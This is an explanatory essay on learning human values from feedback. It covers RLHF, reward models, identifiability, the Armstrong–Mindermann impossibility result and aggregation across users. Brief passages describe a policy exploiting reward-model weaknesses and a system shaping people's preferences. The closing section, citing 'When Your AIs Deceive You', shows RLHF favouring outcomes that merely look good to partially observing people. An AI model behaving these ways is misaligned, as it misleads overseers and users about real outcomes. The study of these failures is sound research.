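# What counts as success in learning human values from feedback

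## Learning values from feedback and three ways to define success

Value learning is the attempt to build a system that works out what people want from what they say, choose or correct. In this field, feedback means any signal people give about what a system should do, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, a demonstration, a correction or a comment on the system's reasoning. Engineers rely on feedback because people can rarely write down in full what they want. For example, nobody has a formula for a considerate letter, though most people recognize one when they read it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the technique to such hard-to-specify problems.

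People sometimes misread, tire, disagree with each other and approve things they later regret, so a method that learns from their feedback learns from flawed evidence. Success for such a method could be defined in three ways. It might have to get human values exactly right, or only right enough that things turn out well. Or perhaps the most anyone can ask is that it do as well as people could do themselves, given the limits of human reasoning.

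### How a system learns from feedback today

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Understanding it requires three terms. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A reward model is an estimate of that function learned from human feedback. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to each possible prompt.

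Engineers begin with a language model trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of prompting a base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush's name, followed by text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To turn such a model into an assistant, people write good answers to sample prompts and engineers train the model to imitate them.

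Imitation has limits because good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators compare answers instead. In one of the survey's examples, taken from a public dataset, the question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the information might be out of date, and the annotator preferred that answer.

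Engineers then fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it gives the probability of the choice as

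$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. If two responses have equal scores, a person picks either with probability one half. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible.

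The last step trains the policy. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is used so that people don't have to rate each response. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), engineers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the updated model's responses and using them to refine the reward model.

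Training does not simply maximize the score, however. As Liu and colleagues set it out, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\tau$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect estimate, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that score well because of some weakness in the reward model but are no better for the user.

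By 2026 people supply less of this feedback directly. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to compare answers, replacing many of the human comparisons. Developers also write rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers to a particular prompt, and specifications, which describe how a model should behave in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, covers AI feedback alongside methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. People still use their judgement, but often earlier, when they choose the principles, and written principles need interpreting just as comparisons do.

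### Target, evidence and behaviour

The phrase "learning what people want" covers three separate questions, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

One way definitions of success differ is in what the system is meant to learn. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can diverge in ordinary situations. A man tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight (his instruction) because he wants to reach a wedding on time (his intention). His past bookings show he always picks the latest departure (his revealed preference), but if he thought about it carefully he would go the day before (his ideal preference). A system could satisfy any one of these and still get the others wrong. Gabriel also separates the technical problem of encoding values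 in a machine from the normative problem of deciding which values to encode, and no amount of comparison data can settle the second.

The RLHF pipeline leaves its target rather vague. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, although the foundations of RLHF draw on all of them. A reward function also requires more precision than people can usually give. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski observes that designers mean something like "good things are roughly in this direction" but write a formula that amounts to "good things are precisely this".

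Every method assumes something about how a person's feedback depends on their values and beliefs. This assumption, called the feedback model, determines how feedback counts as evidence about the target. For example, the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula makes the chance of choosing a response depend only on the difference between two scores, so it does not separately account for an annotator who misunderstood the question or liked being flattered. Another feedback model, applied to the same choices, could support a different conclusion about what the annotator values.

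How the finished system behaves is a separate question again. The reward model only scores the policy's actions, and the policy may act well on the prompts it met in training but badly on others. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued in the comments on Demski's post *Recursive Quantilizers II* that a training scheme may rest on a simple and incorrect reading of feedback and still produce a system that interprets instructions much more carefully. If he is right, a flaw in the feedback model is a reason to examine the system's behaviour but does not by itself prove that the behaviour is bad.

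### Three standards, and a case that separates them

The standards that researchers have in mind when they argue about success come to this:

- The exact-capture standard: a method succeeds if the system has learned what people want, with no error that could change a choice.
- The good-enough standard: a method succeeds if the errors that remain are too small, or too well contained, to spoil outcomes.
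- The bounded-reasoning standard: a method succeeds if it does as well as people could do given the limits of human reasoning.

In easy cases all of them agree. They come apart when people approve something they should not have.

Suppose a brother and sister ask an assistant to draft a care plan for their mother, who lives alone and has early dementia. They read the six-page plan one evening after work, like it and approve it. The rota on page four sends five different carers to the house each week, because that costs least. Both siblings know that unfamiliar faces upset their mother badly, and they would happily have paid more for one regular carer, but neither looked closely at the rota.

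By the exact-capture standard, the method has failed. The assistant ranked the cheap rota above the familiar carer, but the family would rank them the other way round, and the difference changed the plan. The family's approval does not change this, because they never considered the rota and so never endorsed it.

We can't apply the good-enough standard until we know what happens next. If the mother has two bad mornings before the daughter complains and the assistant redraws the rota, the error did little harm and the family contained it. A plan that left her alone overnight when she was likely to fall would fail the standard, even if the family had read it no more carelessly than the rota.

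A method fails the bounded-reasoning standard if people could have caught the flaw by reasoning better. The family could have caught this one with another half hour, or by asking how many different people would be coming to the house, so the method fails even if the two bad mornings are soon forgotten. Suppose instead that the plan moves two of her medicines to the same hour, they interact in a way that no doctor or pharmacist could have foreseen, and she ends up in hospital. The outcome is bad, but the method still meets the bounded-reasoning standard because no human reasoning would have done better. A method can therefore meet one of these two standards without meeting the other. Whether it meets the bounded-reasoning standard also depends heavily on what "could" allows, since an extra half hour, a nurse's advice and a large team of AI assistants are all ways of reasoning better than the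 family did that evening.

If the approval goes back into training, families' occasional mistakes in approving such rotas will mostly average out over a large dataset. But if nearly everyone skims page four, the reward model will learn from the resulting approvals and keep giving rotas like this one high scores.

Neither Demski nor Shah required flawless feedback or a flawless formula for success, but they disagreed about how much a method must guarantee without them. In late 2020 Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed what an ideal learner of human norms would need, including the ability to learn when no piece of feedback and no formula for success is perfect. Shah replied in January 2021 that the list was stronger than necessary. He thought a way of interpreting feedback might miss some of what people want and still be right enough to lead to good outcomes.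 He preferred an aim he found in Demski's follow-up post, that a method should do as well as we could do given the limits of human reasoning, which seemed to him "more achievable and more tied to what we care about".

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How strict the standard should be depends on what the system is for. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. If humanity disappeared, such a system could rebuild the kind of civilization we would want. In narrow value learning, the system learns the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. A narrow system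 may correct mistakes the person would recognize, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals in an attempt to serve the person's deeper values.

In the care-plan case, the narrow task is to arrange this month's visits the way the family is trying to arrange them. The ambitious task would be to learn how the family would weigh their mother's independence against her safety over the coming years, in circumstances none of them has imagined, and to act on that judgment without asking them again.

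Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard because it requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. It also requires extending those answers to unfamiliar subjects, such as population ethics (how to value the creation of new lives) and unforeseen technologies. In many such cases, he doubts that there is any unified fact about what a person wants. He does not think a shortage of data is the main difficulty, and he says it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

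*What is narrow value learning?*, an essay by Shah, defines the terms somewhat differently. Ambitious value learning means defining the best behaviour, for instance by inferring a function that can evaluate situations humans have never met. Narrow value learning means getting the behaviour we want within some domain. Shah's definition therefore includes simple imitation of a person, even if the system never represents a goal, whereas Christiano's is about learning goals. When a reader raised this difference, Shah replied that both definitions were pointing at the same thing. His version does make it clearer that narrowness is a matter of degree. Learning which food someone likes is very narrow, while learning their life goals and helping to achieve them is much less so. With a wide enough domain, narrow value learning becomes ambitious value learning.

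An ambitious system has to act well when nobody is left to correct it, so a small error in its model of human values can affect its decisions indefinitely. It therefore seems to need a nearly exact model, or at least a strong argument that the remaining errors will stay harmless. People continue to oversee a narrow system and can object later, so Christiano asks less of it. Where our preferences are inconsistent or underdetermined, he says, we should be happy if the system does at least as well as a human and makes improvements that humans would reliably recognize as improvements. This is close to the bounded-reasoning standard.

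Narrow learning may not be enough for long, because machines may come to make long-term plans far better than ours, and people will want to use those plans, including ones no human would have thought of. Christiano accepts this concern but thinks the narrow approach can do more than it first appears to. People already have some very general subgoals, such as understanding the world better, acquiring resources and staying in effective control of the AI systems they use. A system could pursue these as inventively as it can and leave people in control of the resulting resources. It could also use what it has learned about a person's short-term aims to remove errors from that person's deliberation, without a theory of their ultimate values. And people who work with capable assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case help with short-term goals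 may be all they need.

This makes the hardest questions about human values somewhat less urgent, but it relies heavily on a few concepts. A system that is supposed to leave people in meaningful control has to learn what meaningful control is, and the concept it learns has to still hold when the system is much more capable than the people who gave the feedback.

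## Exact capture and what feedback can determine

The safest thing to ask of an ambitious system is that it learn human values exactly. Whether any method could do that depends on what "exactly" means. From the most demanding to the least, it could mean:

- Identical reward: the system has learned the person's own reward function, number for number.
- Equivalent reward: the learned function may differ from the person's, but only in ways that never alter the best policy, whatever the environment.
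- Same choice: the system chooses as the person's values would have it choose in every situation that will actually arise. Its numbers may be wrong elsewhere.

The exact-capture standard only rules out errors that could change a choice, so an identical reward is more than it needs.

### Differences that never matter

Suppose an errand robot can drive straight home, or stop at the pharmacy and then drive home with the medicine. Its owner gives the second leg of a trip half the weight of the first. Here are three reward functions for the robot:

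| Step | Original | Scaled | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight home | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Drive to the pharmacy | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Drive home from the pharmacy | 8 | 80 | −2 |
| **Total, straight home** | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| **Total, via the pharmacy** | 1 + ½·8 = 5 | 10 + ½·80 = 50 | 6 + ½·(−2) = 5 |

The pharmacy route wins under all of them. The middle column is the original multiplied by ten, which is positive scaling, and it obviously changes no ranking. The last column comes from potential shaping. To shape a reward function, pick a number $\Phi$ for each place (here 10 for the pharmacy and 0 everywhere else) and set

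$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the place the robot leaves, $a$ is its action, $s'$ is the place it reaches and $\gamma$ is the discount, here one half. The robot collects a bonus for arriving at the pharmacy and pays it back on leaving, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. Only the number for the starting place would remain, and that is the same for every route.

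Anyone who read the last column as a list of the owner's values would think that the owner loves pharmacies and dislikes getting medicine. So the individual numbers in a reward function are poor evidence of what someone cares about, and we don't need an identical reward function when only one person's choices are involved. Scale does matter when we add two people's reward functions, because multiplying one by ten gives that person ten times the weight.

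### What each kind of data identifies

Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for most of the kinds of data used in reward learning. For each kind, they asked which changes to the true reward function would leave the data unchanged, so that no learner could detect them. They then asked whether those changes could affect the intended use of the learned function, such as finding the best policy.

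| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the best actions, shown by a perfect decision-maker | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Actions of someone who errs at random, and less often when an error costs more | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action while the average stays put | Yes |
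| Comparisons of whole courses of action, with random errors of that kind | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Comparisons that include short stretches of action, with the same errors | Only the rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons with no errors at all | Positive scaling at least, and in some environments much more | Not always |

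A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Suppose a daughter ranks a visit from the usual carer above a visit from a stranger, and a stranger above no visit. Her ranking fits scores of 10, 9 and 0, but it also fits 10, 1 and 0. Now suppose the agency offers a choice between a certain visit from a stranger and an even chance of the usual carer or nobody. The gamble is worth 5 under both sets of scores, so she should refuse it if a stranger is worth 9 and take it if a stranger is worth 1. A ranking without errors can't show which scores are right. But if she makes random mistakes, and makes fewer when more is at stake, the rate at which she prefers no visit to a stranger shows how far apart the two are.

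Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the precise form of the errors. They also assume infinite data that exactly matches the learning algorithm's model of how the data is generated. They note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational (their term for making random errors, with worse errors being rarer).

The "yes" entries apply only to the environment in which the data were collected. Suppose that in one town a carer sent by bus arrives on time half the time. A reward function that gives 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late averages 5, and so does the reverse. Demonstrations in that town reveal only the average, so both functions fit. In a town where nine buses in ten are on time, the first function values sending the carer by bus at 9 and the second at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when reward can depend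 on where an action ends up, demonstrations from one environment put essentially no constraint on the value of any action whose likely results differ in another. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but a system can reach same-choice capture for the conditions it learned in and still be far from an equivalent reward.

### A complete record of behaviour

These theorems all assume a known link between values and choices. Christiano asked how far we could get without one, in what he called the easy goal inference problem. It allows unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open.

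Such a table leaves nothing to predict. It lists what the person buys when rested and when exhausted, the diets they start and the evenings when they quit. But it doesn't mark which entries were mistakes. A system that copied the table would repeat the person's mistakes and do exactly as well as they do. To do better, it has to discard some entries, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to decide which. Christiano calls that model "the main affair" of learning goals from behaviour.

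Ordinary machine learning does not provide a model of how people depart from their goals, because it selects models for accurate prediction, and a model can predict every action correctly no matter which decisions it labels good or bad. Christiano doubts that describing these departures is any easier than describing everything people do. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was badly posed. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hoped to learn.

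He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. Driving from one place to another may be such a domain, he says, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't.

### One policy, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this difficulty as a theorem. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents the person's values, and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns those values into actions, including any biases. Together these produce the person's policy, $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees the policy and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

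For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner produces the policy regardless of which reward function it receives.

The daughter picks the usual carer when she books at her desk during the day, but takes the first name on the list when she books on her phone late at night. Let $R$ assign 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to the alternative.

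| Explanation | What she values | How she pursues it | What a helper serving those values would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | Picks the highest score | What she books now |
| Perfectly anti-rational | $-R$ | Picks the lowest score | First name by day, usual carer at night |
| No preferences | Nothing | Follows the policy regardless | Anything |
| Tired at night | The usual carer, always | Picks well by day and badly at night | The usual carer, always |

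All four explanations predict every booking correctly, so no amount of observation, in any number of situations, would help an observer choose between them. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues studied, some of which shrink with data from more environments.

The loss from guessing wrong can be very large. Regret is the value lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best available one. For any policy the helper follows, its regret if she values $R$ plus its regret if she values $-R$ equals the gap between the best and worst results possible under $R$, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that gap. Hence a helper that knows her behaviour perfectly, but assumes nothing about her rationality, cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

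A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, even though most people would call it absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this with the most general measure of simplicity they knew, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any explanation that fits must yield the policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The rational, anti-rational and no-preference explanations each consist of the policy plus a line or two of code, which puts them close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also takes very little code. So whatever the sensible explanation is, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.

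They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the three degenerate ones, because it has to contain a detailed account of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of such effects for every kind of decision. The argument about twins doesn't depend on this conjecture and holds in any programming language that can express a change of sign briefly. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help either, since the no-preference explanation takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

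### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these assumptions from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and think a few simple ones, combined with enough data, might be all a learner needs.

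One candidate assumption is that stated regret is sincere. Suppose the daughter remarks one morning that she should have looked for the usual carer instead of taking the first name on the list, but never says anything like this about the bookings she makes at her desk. Without the assumption, the remark is just more behaviour, and each explanation can be adjusted to fit it. If we assume she means it, the rational and no-preference explanations fail, because under them she has nothing to regret. If we also take her silence about the desk bookings as contentment, the anti-rational explanation fails too, which leaves the explanation that she chose badly because she was tired.

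The assumption is sometimes false. People apologize for decisions they would make again, and they regret sensible bets that lost. People also make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever picks the assumptions therefore has some influence over which values the system finds.

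A more systematic candidate is resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose building it into the learner. The learner would then treat the late-night booking as a shortcut that saves effort, and would count her decisions as better evidence of her values when she had thought about them for longer. They suggest this may succeed where simplicity failed. It does make the anti-rational daughter very implausible, since nobody saves effort by reliably finding the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which human biases were efficient in our ancestors' surroundings. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it equates human goals with those of evolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't equate the two, but they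 do assume that people are trying to act reasonably. That is also a normative assumption, though few people would reject it.

### Learning the biases from data

Another option is to assume much less and let a learner discover how people go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this. Its example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes all errors are random can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later.

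The researchers built simulated demonstrators that moved around small grid worlds with a few good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square, and each type also came in a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the demonstrators planned, then used it to infer what the demonstrators wanted. To measure success, they computed the optimal plan for the inferred reward and recorded how much true reward that plan earned, as a share of the maximum possible.

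No method could start from nothing, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so Shah and colleagues allowed some help. All versions assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar worlds. One version also saw the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another started from a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and adjusted it from there. Averaged over all the demonstrators, the results were:

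| What the learner assumed or was given | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is perfect | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator makes random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned planning, with some true rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planning, starting near perfect | 86.4% |
| Learned planning, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases beat assuming the wrong ones. In the bottom row, however, the learner without the head start got almost nothing, even though it could predict behaviour. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, this learner predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's actions in new grids, against 63.6% for the learner that started near perfect. Yet it learned almost nothing about what the behaviour was for, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

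The neural planner also did worse than an exact planning program when demonstrators were perfect. The exact program recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network that had seen true rewards recovered 86.9%. But the exact program assumed perfection, and it recovered only 8.7% when demonstrators planned correctly but erred at random. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle course between flexible methods and known facts about human bias. They tested only simulated demonstrators on simple tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. The finding that the starting point matters is easier to generalize, because the impossibility result predicts it.

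A bias can even help the learner infer what a person values, if the learner already knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about those rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

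### Evidence from inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether other evidence could do better. They discuss a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only with four tens. Alice calls, and her call is consistent with two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big and have guessed from his manner that he holds the tens.

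The processes that led to the call differ, though. In one, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the procedure would know what she wanted, as long as they also knew which part represented winning and which represented Bob's manner. In a program, we could learn this from the variable names, if we trusted them. A brain has no labels, so neuroscientists would have to establish what each part represents, and that takes interpretation too.

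People's writing is easier to access. In it they often explain themselves and criticize each other, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models trained on it may approximate the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest". The theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour. But a model that learns which actions people call mistakes also learns many of their shared normative assumptions, and this may well be the most practical way to supply them.

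### Whether there is one exact thing to capture

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there is always a right reward function to find. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not think them equally good, which they call a preferential gap.

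Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from a tie. If the options were tied, a slightly higher salary in the new country should settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function at best approximates what someone wants.

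This does not rule out exact capture. With other tools, such as a separate score for each value or a range instead of a single number, a system could represent the gap correctly. Exact capture would then include identifying where a person has no answer, and a system that had learned this would ask or avoid making the decision.

Preferences that people form while choosing are harder to deal with. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people often evaluate options in several respects, find a way to trade these off that suits the occasion, and only then have a preference. If so, the system's question helps produce the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Suppose the assistant asks the daughter about money before her mother's bad mornings, and she settles on a cheaper plan than she would have chosen with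 the questions reversed. Neither plan is more truly what she wanted all along. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could do well by shaping what people come to want.

How often this happens matters a great deal, and it surely varies. Strangers upset the mother whether or not anyone asks her about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one of their values against another, but reject it as a general account of what someone values.

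In *Learning Normativity*, Demski takes the target to be normativity, by which he means correct behaviour, in the loose sense of the word "should". He sees norms as the result of a complicated negotiation between people, and he compares correct behaviour to correct use of a language. A fluent speaker can usually tell right from wrong uses of English, but no rulebook defines them. Some old rules, such as the ban on split infinitives, forbid sentences that good writers produce all the time. Majority judgement does not define correctness either. If most people misspell "minuscule", their spelling is still wrong, although it may become right if they keep it up for long enough.

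If values are like correct usage in a language, a learner can be clearly right or wrong about many cases even though nobody can write down the standard. Rules and majority votes are both good evidence of correct usage, but a learner that treated either as final would pick up its mistakes. Correct usage also changes as speakers keep negotiating it, so nobody has a finished version to check a learner against. This is true even if correct usage is some function, however complicated, of what speakers do and how they correct each other, and a system could perhaps learn that function exactly.

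### When people disagree

All this concerns one person, or a community that mostly agrees. But the developers of a widely used assistant collect comparisons from many people who want different things, and usually fit one reward model to all the comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the result the utility of a "mythical user" and ask how well it serves the real users.

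They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each possible response, and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry rule based on their own utilities. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

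Suppose an assistant can write in a dozen styles, and $\beta$ is 5. Of every 100 users, 20 can follow only the plain style, so they get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from any other style. The remaining 80 get 0 from the plain style and 0.1 from each of the others. When the 20 compare plain with another style, they choose plain 99.3% of the time. The 80 prefer the other style only slightly, so they still choose plain 37.8% of the time. Overall, the plain style wins 50.1% of its comparisons, and any two of the other styles split evenly. Every comparison is therefore almost even in the data, although the plain style gives an average utility of 0.20 and every other style gives 0.08.

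With a slightly smaller minority the plain style wins exactly half the time, and then no quantity of such comparisons can reveal that it is special. Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that when each user gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 for $\beta = 5$. The feedback model here is correct and the data are unlimited. With many repeated comparisons from one person, a learner could recover that person's utilities up to a constant and reach a distortion of 1. It is mixing people together that loses the information about how strongly each of them feels.

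More comparisons from each user could help, because an elaborate method might detect that the same people choose the plain style every time. RLHF does not use that information, so the bound still applies to it. RLHF can also do much worse than the bound. When training has to keep the policy close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, because the reward model is fitted mostly to the pairs that annotators see often and may misrank two responses that the policy has to choose between. This result depends on annotators comparing a very different mix of responses from the one the starting model would produce, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in head-to-head comparisons, and it does no worse than the bound.

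These are worst cases built for a proof, so 2.53 does not measure any assistant in use. They do show that an ordinary set of comparisons may not determine even a simple target like average welfare. Averaging also requires putting everyone's utilities on one scale, and choosing that scale means deciding how much each person counts.

### How much exactness is left

Learning a reward function identical to the person's own is not worth pursuing when only one person is involved, because no choice depends on an exact match. It would matter for adding several people's values together, but feedback can't supply the common scale this requires, which has to come from a decision about fairness.

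A learner can recover an equivalent reward, but only if the person has complete and fairly steady preferences, the learner's normative assumptions are true of that person, and the data cover enough different environments to rule out functions that agree only in the original one. These conditions might all hold for the errand robot's owner. But the evidence on gaps in preferences and on preferences formed while choosing makes it doubtful that a single function represents a person's values as a whole.

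Same-choice capture is the most defensible standard, but it needs amending. When someone's values don't settle a choice, a system should count as correct if it takes any option the person would not rank below another. When people want different things, somebody has to decide how to weigh their wishes before there is a single choice for the system to match. In a limited domain with settled preferences, such as which carer visits the mother next month, a method could meet the amended standard, provided it has the right account of how the family's choices and complaints arise from what they want.

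## Fixed models of what feedback means

Every method of learning from feedback relies on a feedback model, stated or not, which is a set of assumptions about what the feedback means. A developer who trains a system to imitate expert answers assumes that the experts wrote what they should have written. One who counts a thumbs-up as a success assumes that people press the button when an answer is good. In standard training, engineers fix this model before they collect any data, and the data can't change it. The model's assumptions therefore limit what the system can learn from feedback, however much people give.

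### The Boltzmann model and a hidden fault

The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula that engineers use to fit reward models is a case of the Boltzmann model, which adds a number $b$ for how reliable the person is. The chance that they prefer option A to option B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are what the options are worth to the person. With $b=0$ the person tosses a coin, and with a very large $b$ they almost always pick the better option. To infer values from choices, a learner runs the formula backwards. If the person picks A in a share $p$ of comparisons, then

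$$R(A)-R(B) = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $b$ is 1 and the daughter picks care plan A over care plan B 88% of the time. Since $\ln(0.88/0.12)$ is about 2, the learner estimates that A is worth about 2 units more to her than B.

Now suppose plan A has a fault the daughter never saw. Nobody comes on Sunday evenings, so her mother doesn't take her tablets, and avoiding this is worth 3 units to the daughter. Her choices made sense for the plan she thought she was reading, but the real plan A is worth 2 − 3 = −1 relative to B. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 after 100 comparisons and from about 1.93 to 2.05 after 10,000, so the learner becomes very sure that A is better when it is worse.

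A wrong value of $b$ is often harmless by comparison. If the daughter's reliability is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it doubles every difference but doesn't change any ranking. The error matters if her reliability varies from topic to topic. Suppose she reads the visiting hours closely ($b=2$) and the medication chart carelessly ($b=0.5$). The learner then counts a one-unit improvement as 2 units if it concerns hours and half a unit if it concerns medication, so the system would give up almost four units of better medication for one unit of better hours.

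### What training rewards when people see only part of the result

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the hidden-fault problem in general. They suppose that a person sees some observation $o$ of what happened, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the full course of events $s$, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief, with Boltzmann errors. Engineers then train on these choices as if the person had seen everything. When each course of events always produces the same observation, $O(s)$, RLHF learns

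$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true value of a course of events. In other words, it learns how good things look to the person, and the policy that maximizes it is the one whose results look best.

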